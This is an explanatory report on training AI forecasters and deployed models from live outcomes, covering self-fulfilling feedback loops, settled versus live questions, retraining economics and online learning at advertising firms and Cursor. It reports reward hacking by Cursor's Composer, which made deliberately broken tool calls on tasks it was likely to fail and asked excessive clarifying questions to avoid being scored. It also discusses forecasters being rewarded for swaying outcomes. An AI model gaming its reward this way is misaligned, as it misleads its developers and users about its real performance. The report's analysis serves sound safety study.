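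The tournaments show that a recent model with search can match professionals without training on its own live outcomes, but they don't show how quickly that model would fall behind if its developer stopped replacing it. Entrants could switch to newer models as these came out, and leading bots relied on recent ones. A newer model may also search better. In one evaluation, FutureSearch, a company that tests AI forecasters, found no sign that Claude Opus 5 knew the outcomes in advance. But it could not rule out that the model's more recent training made its research more targeted, because the model was more familiar with the news of spring 2026. A model trained before a political party was founded may not search for that party.

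### What search lets back in

Searching the news does not adjust a model based on how its forecasts compare with outcomes, so search alone does not train it to make forecasts that change events. The news it reads can still reflect the effects of its earlier forecasts.

In the start-up example, suppose the model publishes a forecast of 90%, later reads about the investors that forecast attracted, and correctly estimates the new chance of success. Each new forecast is then closer to 50%, the only accurate one. Supervised retraining follows the same path, but here each step takes only a search.

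In the bank-run example, a model that starts at 70% would likewise read about withdrawals its own forecast had caused and raise the forecast towards 90%, even though its weights are frozen and it receives no reward.

A model may also retrieve its own forecast from the web and count it as independent evidence. Suppose it starts at 50% and retrieves one piece of evidence that justifies 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. It publishes 60%, and a news site repeats the figure. If the model retrieves the article and counts the same evidence again, its odds become 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69%. A third round gives odds of 3.375, or 77%. The evidence still justifies only 60%. The error comes from counting the same evidence repeatedly, so it would appear even if nobody acted on the forecast.

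The material for such loops is already public. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a searchable web page of probabilities and written reasoning from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. A developer can block pages that name its own model, but it is harder to filter out an article whose author read the forecast without mentioning it, or a market price that moved because traders read it.

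### Learning from outcomes without changing weights

Once a system records how its forecasts turned out and uses the record for later ones, it has the feedback that online training would provide. Several forecasting systems from 2026 do this:

- *Self-Evolving Time-Series Forecasting Agents with Episodic Memory and Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes FASE, in which a language model chooses among forecasting tools. When the true value arrives, FASE compares the candidate forecasts with it, stores the case, and from time to time updates a ranking of which tools to use.
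- *Live-Evo* (2026) keeps a bank of past experiences and a bank of guidelines for using them. It gives more or less weight to each experience according to how much it helped, and writes a new guideline when an old one performs badly.
- *ForecastCompass* (2026) compares the reasoning behind a forecast with a second analysis made once the answer is known. From the differences it revises its notes on which factors matter and how confident to be.

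Whether such a record rewards influence depends on what the system keeps. Return to the start-ups, and suppose the model has published 50% for some and 90% for others, each with separate investors. One possible record says that 74% of the start-ups with a 90% forecast succeeded. A model that reads this will lower its 90% forecasts, just as supervised training would. Another record gives the average Brier scores: 0.25 for forecasts of 50% and 0.218 for forecasts of 90%. A model that reads this may conclude that confident forecasts work better and make more of them, as reinforcement learning would. Both records describe the same events. (This comparison is worked out here from the earlier example and has not come from an experiment.)

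Selecting prompts by live score has the same effect as the second record, because a prompt that asks for decisive forecasts can score highest by influencing investors. The selection corresponds to the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, whether it is done by a program such as GEPA or by a person looking at a leaderboard.

FASE is partly protected against this because it scores all the candidate forecasts against one revealed value. If the candidates are close together, the gain from influencing the outcome largely cancels out, as it does when several sampled forecasts share an outcome.

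None of this matters if the forecasts cannot affect the events. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four leading models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament, placed virtual bets, and reflected on each match afterwards, given only the final score. This is outcome feedback during deployment, but a research project's forecasts probably didn't affect the matches. A system that used the same loop to forecast bank failures or funding rounds, and published its forecasts, could affect the outcomes.

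Replacing a model may not remove what the old one learned. The notes that *ForecastCompass* builds up also improved forecasts in later periods and forecasts made by a different language model. This helps developers who upgrade often, but it also means that lessons drawn from outcomes the old model influenced can pass to a successor that has never published a forecast. A developer who wants to remove those lessons has to check the notes and prompts as well as the training data.

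Some in-context updating needs no outcomes. In *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026), agents forecast the same question on successive days, from four days to one day before it resolves, and keep notes on it. With the model, tools and search budget held fixed, repeating the forecast explained only part of the improvement, so the notes also seem to help. The agents don't learn the outcome while they are working on the question. Their notes could still include news that an earlier forecast had caused, but they receive no score that would reward them for causing it.

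## Do forecasting models need live outcomes, or will settled questions do?

Training on settled questions, whose answers the developer already knows, can make a language model a much better forecaster, and no experiment has shown that live outcomes work better. Only live training, in which the model forecasts events before they happen and then learns from the results, can reward it for influencing those events.

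Training on either live outcomes or settled questions can teach a model forecasting skills that are useful in any year, such as weighing evidence and avoiding overconfidence. It can also update the model's knowledge of how evidence relates to outcomes under current conditions, such as how a central bank now responds to inflation. A developer would have to keep training as the world changes only to keep this knowledge current.

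### Training on settled questions

To train a model on a settled question, a developer has to hide from it everything published after the forecast date. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues used an automated system to write yes/no questions from news published before a given date. A separate language model with access to later news worked out the answers. The team trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,120 of these questions. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome.

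Training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 later questions from Metaculus, the 27% gain mentioned earlier. Its calibration error, the average gap between its probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.22 to 0.10. It also beat an untrained model seven times its size, which scored 0.211. Before training, however, the smaller model was only slightly better than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

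Developers can produce settled questions in bulk. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into roughly 52,000 questions with short written answers, such as the name of a country's next prime minister. They discarded more than 90% of the candidates. Over 40% of the questions that passed the earlier checks contained their own answers, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. OpenForecaster, the 8-billion-parameter model they trained on the filtered set, had a better Brier score on later questions than the much larger gpt-oss-120b.

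In both of these projects, the researchers' software chose which articles the model read. Afifi and colleagues instead trained their Polymarket forecaster to search for itself. For each of 2,113 questions, it could take up to ten steps, including three web searches, before giving a probability. Its reward was one minus the Brier score. Training reduced its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and its average number of searches from 3.8 to 2.25. After training, it also gave a forecast almost every time, up from 79%.

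Training improved the model's calibration, but its Brier score of 0.254 is slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. The frontier models it narrowly beat also scored worse than 0.25. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%, but the market's forecasts still scored 0.189.

*AlphaBet* describes a way to get more from each settled event, which is to have the model forecast it as of several different dates. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. On events from March to May 2026, the Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.668 for a version trained on one date per event. (These scores add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so they are higher than scores for yes/no questions. Giving every answer the same probability scored 0.771.)

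### A live training loop

The live system in *FutureWorld* runs on a daily cycle:

1. The system collects upcoming events from 72 websites and writes yes/no questions about them. It produces about 2,000 usable questions a day and keeps 500, chosen to cover a balanced range of subjects.
2. At 20:00, the model receives the questions, which should resolve the next day. It searches the web at least once and makes four separate forecasts for each question.
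3. The system stores each forecast with the searches and reasoning that led to it.
4. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes.
5. It rewards each forecast with its negative Brier score and updates the model's weights.

Over five days, the system failed to retrieve an outcome for about 36% of the questions because of postponements, cancellations or late reporting. It discarded those questions, which left about 320 a day for training.

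The researchers trained three small open models, with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters each, for eight days and saved a copy of each model after every day. They then tested all nine versions of each model, including the untrained one, on the same 500 questions on the same day. Scores generally improved with each day of training. The trained models also beat the untrained ones on a separate set of multiple-choice and numerical questions, although they had trained only on yes/no questions.

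### What the eight days show

The researchers tested every version on the same questions, but the later versions had trained on more questions as well as more recent ones. The final version had trained on about 2,500 questions, eight times as many as the version saved after the first day. Training on 2,500 questions from a year earlier might have produced the same improvement, but the researchers did not train a model that way. The later versions may therefore have improved at forecasting in general, with little or no benefit from the questions being recent.

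Eight days is also a short time for the world to change. The base models came out in 2024 and 2025, and the system's published benchmark results are from April and May 2026. If the models did learn about current conditions, they were probably learning what had changed in the months since their original training. They might have learned the same things from settled questions from those months.

The models may also have learned to look up other people's forecasts. *FutureWorld* did not block prediction markets, and Afifi and colleagues found that access to the market price improved Brier scores by 0.04 to 0.075, several times as much as their training did. *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, an online essay by a developer of forecasting models, reports that training a model to predict prices in busy markets helped little on other kinds of question. The essay attributes this to the model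 learning to find a good forecast online instead of working one out.

The size of the gain is also uncertain because the main test took place on a single day. A fall in share prices can decide many financial questions at once, so 500 questions from one day provide less evidence than 500 unrelated ones.

The models probably had a negligible effect on events, since the paper describes no audience for their forecasts. But if the developer published the forecasts and people acted on them, the effect would enter the training data. For example, one of the system's questions is about the price of hogs in China. If farmers rushed to sell because the system forecast a fall, their sales could help cause it. The outcome retrieved the next evening would reflect those sales, and so would the reward. Scoring a question's four forecasts relative to one another would cancel only part of this effect.

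### Why developers go live

The most practical advantage of live training is that the answers cannot leak, because they do not exist yet. Leaks are common with settled questions. For *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for material on 393 settled Metaculus questions, using its date filter to exclude anything from after each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page still contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. For example, the results for a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024 included a 2016 article whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023.

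Search results that leak the answer make a forecaster look far better than it is. On 93 questions for which the search had turned up the answer, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.108 with the most revealing pages and 0.242 with pages that didn't leak the answer. A model trained with a search tool that leaks answers can earn high rewards by finding them, without learning to forecast.

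Even the order of search results can leak information about later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "wuhan" limited to articles from before the Covid-19 pandemic. Prominent results were about the city's virology institute, which became famous only later.

Developers can prevent many leaks without using live outcomes. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of the news and excluded articles from the month before each question's resolution date. *AlphaBet* likewise restricts searches to a dated archive. But these restrictions can remove evidence that a real forecaster would have had.

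A model can score well on a question even when its information is badly outdated. The model that Afifi and colleagues trained was asked, in a question dated June 11, 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. It found an article from August 2024, and the leak filter blocked both pages it tried to open. Its notes still listed what Trump might do "if elected 2024" as an uncertainty. It forecast 20%, and the question resolved as no, which gave it a good score of 0.04.

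Skill learned from archived pages can carry over to live forecasting. *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* describes a model trained on settled questions with tools that showed only older versions of the web. In March 2026 the model entered live Metaculus competitions and won a few hundred dollars, which is encouraging but weak evidence. It forecast better with live search tools than with the archived ones it had trained on.

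Live events also keep supplying new questions, but news archives supply them faster. At about 320 usable questions a day, *FutureWorld* would need more than five months to collect as many as Chandak and colleagues made from existing articles. They rejected live training because waiting for events to resolve is too slow. The wait depends on how far ahead the forecast looks, from one day for tomorrow's temperature to three months for a three-month forecast. Live training is therefore most practical for short-term questions, which leave people the least time to act on a forecast.

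A fixed collection of settled questions loses value over time. The original training data of newer base models may cover the events, so a developer who adopts one needs questions settled after its cutoff. Some older events may remain usable. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests training on past events whose outcomes models recall poorly. It gives the example of a model trained on 7,000 pairs of research ideas to predict which idea in each pair would perform better. The model was right 77% of the time on pairs from after its cutoff, while models without this training did no better than chance. It is still unknown whether such training improves forecasts of world events.

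### Skill or freshness?

Settled outcomes can be just as recent as live ones, which weakens the remaining argument for live training, that it keeps a model up to date. A developer could save web pages today, wait for tomorrow's events, and then train a model to forecast those events from the saved pages. The model would learn from outcomes one day old without having made any forecast in advance.

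Most training on settled questions has in fact used fairly recent ones. The dates of four projects show why their results cannot separate skill from freshness either:

| Source | Training questions | Training period | Test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 5,120 | July 2024 to January 2025 | From February 2025 |
| Chandak and colleagues | About 52,000 | January 2024 to April 2025 | May to August 2025 |
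| *AlphaBet* | 1,028 | August 2025 to February 2026 | March to May 2026 |
| Thinking Machines | About 10,000 | August 2024 to December 2025 | April to June 2025 |

In the first three rows, the test begins as soon as the training period ends, so recent knowledge could have contributed to the gains. In the last row, the training questions for Mantic's forecaster continue for months after its test tournament, so the result does not measure how well the model would forecast events later than its training. A training question from the autumn could have revealed what happened in the spring.

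Two findings from Chandak and colleagues suggest that much of the gain from training is skill rather than fresh knowledge of world events. First, they found no notable difference between training on questions in date order and in random order. If the latest outcomes were especially valuable, one might expect training on them last to help. This is only a hint, since both versions trained on the same questions. Second, the training improved calibration on general knowledge and science questions unrelated to forecasting, which fresh knowledge of world events would not explain.

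*AlphaBet* separates finding evidence from using it. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06. When a single model read the articles found by each, its score was only 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained model's articles than with the untrained model's. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities. The trained model was also better by 0.035 when neither had any articles, which could reflect better calibration, fresher knowledge or both.

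The clearest evidence that forecasting models can improve without fresh outcomes comes from training that used no outcomes at all. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) had a second language model grade a forecaster's searches and reasoning without knowing what happened. Rewarding the forecaster based on these grades improved its Brier score on 229 ForecastBench questions from 0.192 to 0.151 with one training algorithm and to 0.176 with another.

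Chai and colleagues chose this method because they think outcomes are a slow and noisy measure of reasoning quality. They had checked 150 forecasts on 30 live questions and found that forecasts with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as those without.

The best evidence for training on fresh data comes from outside event forecasting. Thomas and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of older and newer examples of software vulnerabilities, and the newer ones gave better results. In another experiment, they found that further training on five-year-old research papers always worked less well than training on current ones. But these experiments tested classification and language modelling, where new terms and categories matter a lot. The benefit for forecasts of world events could be larger or smaller.

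### An experiment that would separate them

A developer could settle the matter by training several versions of one base model on equal amounts of data of different ages. Suppose the base model's knowledge ends in June 2025. The developer prepares four versions:

- **Untrained.** The base model as it is.
- **Old.** Trained on 5,000 questions settled between July and September 2025.
- **Recent.** Trained on 5,000 questions settled between July and September 2026, using saved web pages.
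- **Live.** Trained on the same questions as the recent version, but with forecasts made before the events and live search.

All four versions then forecast the same new questions, which open in October 2026 or later, with the same search tools. If L is the average Brier score on those questions, the total improvement splits into three parts:

skill gain = L(untrained) − L(old)

freshness gain = L(old) − L(recent)

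live gain = L(recent) − L(live)

For example, scores of 0.240, 0.200, 0.192 and 0.192 would mean a skill gain of 0.040, a freshness gain of 0.008 and no gain from going live. The developer would then have a small reason to use recent questions and no reason to train on live forecasts. All the forecasts should stay private during the experiment so that none of them can affect the outcomes.

The old and recent questions should be alike in subject, difficulty, time to resolution and share of "yes" answers. The share matters because a model can gain a lot just by learning how often questions resolve "yes". Thinking Machines reports that in Mantic's test, always answering 18.8%, the share of "yes" answers in the previous tournament, scored 22.3, more than half the untrained model's 38.6. If the recent questions had a share closer to the test's, the version trained on them could score higher for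 that reason alone.

Both training sets come from after the base model's cutoff, so the model cannot remember the answers.

The test also needs many questions. Suppose the difference between two versions' squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.1 from question to question. With 500 independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.0045, so a gain of 0.008 from training on fresh outcomes could be chance. With 2,500 questions, the standard error falls to 0.002. The questions should resolve over many weeks, and the developer should repeat each training run to see how much the results vary by chance.

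The results should be reported by subject as well as overall, because an average could hide a large gain from fresh outcomes on monetary policy questions if there were no gain on sport questions. Thomas and colleagues found that models trained only on the last five years of web text usually predicted the next year's web pages and biomedical papers better than models trained on all years, but had no clear advantage on arXiv papers.

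An easier test is to freeze the trained versions and compare them again on new questions six months later. An advantage from skill should mostly last, even if one from fresh knowledge shrinks as that knowledge ages. The saved versions from *FutureWorld* would be enough for a first attempt. If the final version still beat the untrained one by as much as before, its eight days of live training had probably taught it mainly how to forecast.

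## How often does it pay to retrain, and who already trains continuously?

Retraining pays when the accuracy it restores is worth more than the retraining costs. Some advertising companies update their models daily or even within minutes, because updates are cheap, accuracy earns money, and people click on an ad soon after seeing it or not at all. The software company Cursor has updated a language-model agent several times a day. Forecasters of world events have less to gain from frequent updates when outcomes take months to arrive.

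### The developer's calculation

Suppose a predictor's staleness cost, its extra loss compared with a refreshed model, grows by c for every month that its training data age. The data are already L months old when the model goes into use, and the developer replaces the model every T months. The extra loss is cL on the model's first day and c(L + T) on its last, so the average is

mean extra loss = c(L + T/2)

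Nobody has measured c for event forecasters. The figures below are illustrative and assume c = 0.002 Brier points a month.

| Schedule | Lag L | Interval T | Mean extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 3 months | 12 months | 0.018 |
| Quarterly | 3 months | 3 months | 0.009 |
| Monthly | 3 months | 1 month | 0.007 |
| Monthly, with a shorter lag | 1 month | 1 month | 0.003 |

Once a developer retrains every few months, the lag between the end of the training data and release matters more than the interval between releases. The training data of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were over four months old at its release in June and seven months old when its successor arrived in September. At the assumed rate, the model's extra loss averaged about 0.011 over that period, of which the lag accounts for about 0.009. Developers use part of any lag for testing, so shortening it may mean less testing.

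To find the best interval, let K be the cost of one retraining and V the value of one unit of loss per month. The total monthly cost is

K/T + cV(L + T/2)

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −K/T² + cV/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2K/(cV))

Suppose retraining costs $90,000 and an improvement of 0.01 in the Brier score is worth $100,000 a month, so V is $10 million. With c = 0.002, the best interval is √(180,000/20,000) = 3 months. If retraining costs only $10,000, the best interval is one month. If it still costs $90,000 but accuracy is four times as valuable, the best interval is six weeks. Cheaper retraining and more valuable accuracy both shorten the interval, but only by the square root of the change.

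The developer doesn't need a precise estimate of c. In the first example, retraining and the loss that builds up between retrainings cost $60,000 a month at the best interval. Retraining twice as often or half as often raises that to $75,000.

The lag L does not affect the best interval. It adds cVL to the monthly cost however often the developer retrains.

The best retraining interval approaches zero as K does. *Online Prediction System for Proactive Autoscaling* (2026) describes a system that predicts how much computing capacity a service will need. Its linear models train in under a second, so the system retrains them for every prediction. They were also more accurate than the neural networks its developers tried.

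Computing is only part of K. A developer also has to pay people to clean the data and check the new model, and a new model can fail in ways the old one didn't. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) covers only periodic retraining, partly because frequent model changes may be difficult in such a heavily regulated industry.

### Schedules and drift alarms

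The formula assumes that accuracy declines steadily. If the world changes in bursts, a developer might do better to retrain when a drift detector raises an alarm.

An alarm does not take the price of retraining into account. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, express that price as a ratio, α, which equals K/V in the notation above. One of their tests was to predict whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall. They compared each method with an ideal schedule, calculated with knowledge of how accurate every model would turn out to be:

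| Method | Retrainings when cheap (α = 0.1) | Total cost | Retrainings when expensive (α = 0.9) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal schedule | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |
| Drift detector (ADWIN) | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Regol and colleagues' method | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |

At α = 0.1, one retraining counts as much as losing 10 percentage points of accuracy for one period. The ideal schedule retrained often at this value and reached 83% accuracy. At α = 0.9, it never retrained and reached 66%. The detector retrained about once at both values, which was too rarely at 0.1 and too often at 0.9. Regol and colleagues' method forecasts the accuracy of the current model and possible replacements, then weighs keeping the current model against replacing it. It came closest to the ideal at both values.

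They also prove a limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile. If moving the training data forward by one period never changes the loss by more than d, the best schedule over H periods retrains at most

H − √(α/d)

times. In the $90,000 example, α is 0.009 and d is 0.002, so the limit over 12 months is nine retrainings. The interval formula recommends four. If one retraining cost more than $2.42 million, the limit would fall below one, and the developer should not retrain that year.

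*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) also found that always retraining beat the paper's more elaborate policy on 12 of 13 data streams when retraining was cheap, but that the elaborate policy did better as retraining became expensive.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, August 2026) compared retraining on a schedule with retraining when an alarm goes off, given a limited number of retrainings. Dasari ran 3,933 simulations with a simple linear classifier on artificial data, network traffic records and loan data. Each simulation allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The table gives average accuracy after the drift began. In the last column, the model adjusted its weights after every outcome and was never fully retrained.

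| Data | Frozen | Fixed schedule | Error alarm | Drift detector | Updated after every outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 50.5% | 65.8% | 61.1% | 58.1% | 77.4% |
| Network intrusions | 28.7% | 84.4% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 96.0% |
| Loan defaults | 48.9% | 70.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 71.5% |

The fixed schedule beat both kinds of alarm on average. The error alarm, which triggers retraining when recent errors exceed a threshold, used 66% to 77% of its retrainings on random noise before the drift began. The drift detector often missed gradual change. On the artificial data, the alarms did slightly better than the schedule only when old patterns kept returning, and that difference could be chance.

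In one setting, the schedule called for retraining every 500 cases, but training and deploying a new model took 520 cases. The system could not start one retraining while another was under way, so it skipped every second one and completed about 10 of the 20 allowed. After abrupt drift, the same delay improved the error alarm's accuracy from 49.3% to 71.7%, because it blocked many of the false alarms that would have used up the allowed retrainings.

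Updating after every outcome did best on all three data sets, and adding full retraining brought no practical benefit. This seems to support continuous training strongly, though the advantage over a fixed schedule was 11.6 percentage points on the first two data sets and only 1.1 on loans. The simulations also gave the model each outcome immediately after its prediction, whereas a real lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay. Dasari added artificial drift to the real data, so the frozen models' large losses don't show how quickly such models decay in practice.

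Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, studied models that predict failures in data centres. Retraining only when a reliable detector found a change used up to 40% less energy than retraining on a fixed schedule. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) trained a model to choose when to retrain a forecaster, and compared its choices with the same number of evenly spaced updates. The results favoured the learned timing, so better alarms may still work where simple ones have failed.

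Retraining some forecasting models too often can reduce accuracy as well as waste money. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that the best retraining interval for predicting a single sales figure was three to four weeks on one data set and eight to ten on another. For forecasts that also estimate uncertainty, it was about two and four weeks, respectively. If the same holds for world events, a forecaster that gives probabilities may need more frequent retraining than one that only names the most likely outcome.

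### Advertising and recommendation

A rare measurement of c in a working system comes from advertising. In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of a model that predicts whether a person will click on an ad, then tested it on data from up to four days after its training data ended. Its advantage over the existing production system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. The measure is the percentage reduction in log loss, adjusted for how common clicks are. Both systems were compared on the same days, so harder days alone would not explain the decline.

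The developers responded by updating the model daily on clicks from the previous three days. The model's data are one to two days old while it is in use, so the mean extra loss is about 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075 points. If the decline stayed linear, weekly updates would raise this loss to 0.225 points, a noticeable part of the model's total advantage of 0.81 points in the main test. The daily updates use little computing compared with serving the model, so K is small.

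The model lost accuracy even though it kept receiving each user's latest activity. In this case, fresh inputs could not replace retraining.

In *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking*, Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of outdated user-history summaries and an outdated model at the Russian company Yandex. Using summaries that were five days old reduced the model's gain by 0.38 points, while using a model that was six months old reduced it by 3.40 points. They conclude that regular retraining matters much more than refreshing the summaries. But the model was left to age for much longer than the summaries. The loss per day was about 0.076 points for the old summaries and about 0.019 for the old model, so inputs went stale roughly four times as fast as weights. The results still show that a model loses a lot when it isn't retrained for months.

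Other companies update much faster:

- Yahoo's advertising system could use an event in its production model within several minutes, according to *Mitigating Divergence of Latent Factors via Dual Ascent* (2021).
- *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation model that trains on a stream of user actions and sends new weights to the live system every 10 minutes.
- In the recommendation system in *CS3* (2026), the cycle from displaying an item to updating the live model usually takes less than an hour.
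- *TAGR* (2026) reports continual training for live-stream advertising at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, where the system serves more than 400 million people a day.

Such training can be expensive. The largest advertising models described in *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) use thousands of graphics processors and train on tens of billions of examples a day. Their developers pay for this because small gains in accuracy are worth a great deal at that scale, so a large V in the formula can offset a large K.

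Fast training can also use outcomes before they are complete. An ad that someone saw a minute ago may still get a click, but a system that trains on it right away counts it as not clicked. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) tested ways to correct for this at Twitter. The methods raised revenue per thousand ad requests by 55% compared with ordinary training without a correction.

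Event forecasters can face the reverse bias. A question about whether a minister will resign before the end of the year can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the deadline. A developer who trains on the questions that have resolved so far will therefore see too many "yes" answers.

Frequent retraining also helps less with long-term forecasts. To learn to forecast events three months ahead, a model needs examples with known outcomes, and the evidence in even the newest of these is three months old. With c = 0.002, a model that learns only from such examples would have an extra loss of at least 3 × 0.002 = 0.006, however often its developer retrained it. Questions that resolve the next day, like those in *FutureWorld*, have almost no such delay.

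Advertising models already learn from outcomes that their own predictions helped to produce. The system uses the model's predictions to choose which ads to show, and people can click only on ads they see. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a similar loop for a model that predicts how fast computing jobs will run on different hardware. Every job the system places adds a measurement to the data for the next night's training.

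In advertising, influencing users is also part of the goal. In a week-long test on live traffic, Ploshkin and colleagues found that their model produced 2.96% more clicks and 4.65% more value for advertisers. A developer who keeps the version with more clicks is deliberately selecting for an effect on people. These systems show that continuous training is practical and profitable, but they cannot show how often it would lead a model judged only on accuracy to change events.

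### Cursor Tab

Cursor announced in September 2025 that it was training its code-completion model, Tab, on users' reactions. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

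0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer.

Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. It moved this fast because its training method adjusts a model using the results of that model's own recent actions. After each update, results from the previous version no longer match the model in training, so Cursor had to deploy the new version to get fresh ones. A developer who uses this method has a reason to deploy often even if c is zero and the world isn't changing.

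Tab also resembles a forecaster, because its suggestion is a prediction of what the programmer will do next, and the programmer can make it come true by accepting it. The reward is the same whether the programmer was about to make the edit anyway or made it only because Tab suggested it. Prompting a good edit is useful in a coding assistant, but a forecaster rewarded the same way could gain from persuading its readers.

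### Cursor Composer

In March 2026, Cursor described similar training for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands to complete programming tasks. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
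2. Its software turns users' responses into rewards.
3. The training program updates the model's weights.
4. Cursor checks the new version on a set of tests and deploys it if nothing important has become worse.

In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. It is unclear how much the five-hour cycle itself contributed to these gains, because Cursor did not report a comparison with a model trained on as much user data but updated less often.

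Cursor's stated reason for training on real use is to remove the mismatch between simulated and real users, not to counter drift. The company can simulate a programmer's computer quite well but finds it much harder to simulate the programmer. Composer is therefore evidence that a company can update a large language model from live outcomes several times a day and consider it worthwhile, but not that staleness pushed the company to do so.

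*Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed systems, also argues for learning continually, on the grounds that largely ignoring the rewards a system receives after deployment leaves "performance on the table indefinitely". Developers may therefore want live feedback even where a frozen model would lose little accuracy.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

Training on live use rewarded Composer for two kinds of behaviour that Cursor did not want.

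The first was a broken tool call. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a bad score. If success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the chance of success is 20%, a real attempt has an expected reward of −0.6, while a discarded example has no effect on training. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples.

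The second was asking the user clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Composer learned to do this because part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

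In both cases, Composer improved its score by keeping likely failures from being scored. A forecaster could learn to do the same if its developer discarded missing or badly formatted forecasts, because training could then favour such errors on the hardest questions. The developer can prevent this by giving every missing forecast a poor score.

However, Composer is an agent, and Cursor intends it to change things. Its behaviour is evidence that a model trained on live feedback can learn to exploit reward gaps that its designers overlooked, but not that a forecaster would learn to influence the events it predicts.

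Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are a greater risk in live training but harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when their work isn't done. This is plausible for coding, although it was monitoring of the editing rate that revealed the excess questions. User scrutiny gives less protection for forecasts. If a published forecast helps cause the bank run it predicted, readers see that it came true and have no failure to report.

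Companies can also use data from one deployed system to train other models. *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* (The Information) reports that SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX has since renamed the product Grok Build. Cursor says the training data for Grok 4.5, a model it built with SpaceX's AI division, included trillions of tokens of real interactions between developers and agents. Cursor also offers the model for finance and legal work. The training data for a model with much wider uses can thus reflect how a deployed system affected its users, even if the model never trains on its own live outcomes.

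## Can developers tell outside drift from drift their own predictor caused?

Developers usually cannot tell outside drift from drift their predictor caused by looking at the data they collect while it is running, because those data show only what happened after the predictions it made. To tell, they need to know what would have happened after different predictions. They can learn this by deliberately varying some predictions, or sometimes by working it out from what they know about how people respond. Both approaches are practical when a predictor handles thousands of similar cases, such as patients or loan applicants, but much harder to use when it forecasts a single election or bank run.

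### What a drift detector measures

Most drift detectors compare two windows, such as last month's cases and this month's, and raise an alarm if they differ enough. Some compare the inputs and others compare the model's errors, but neither comparison shows why the data changed. The result also depends on which windows the developer picks. A hospital that compares January with July may find a change in its patients that it would miss by comparing one January with the next. For this reason, *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) calls drift detection ill-posed.

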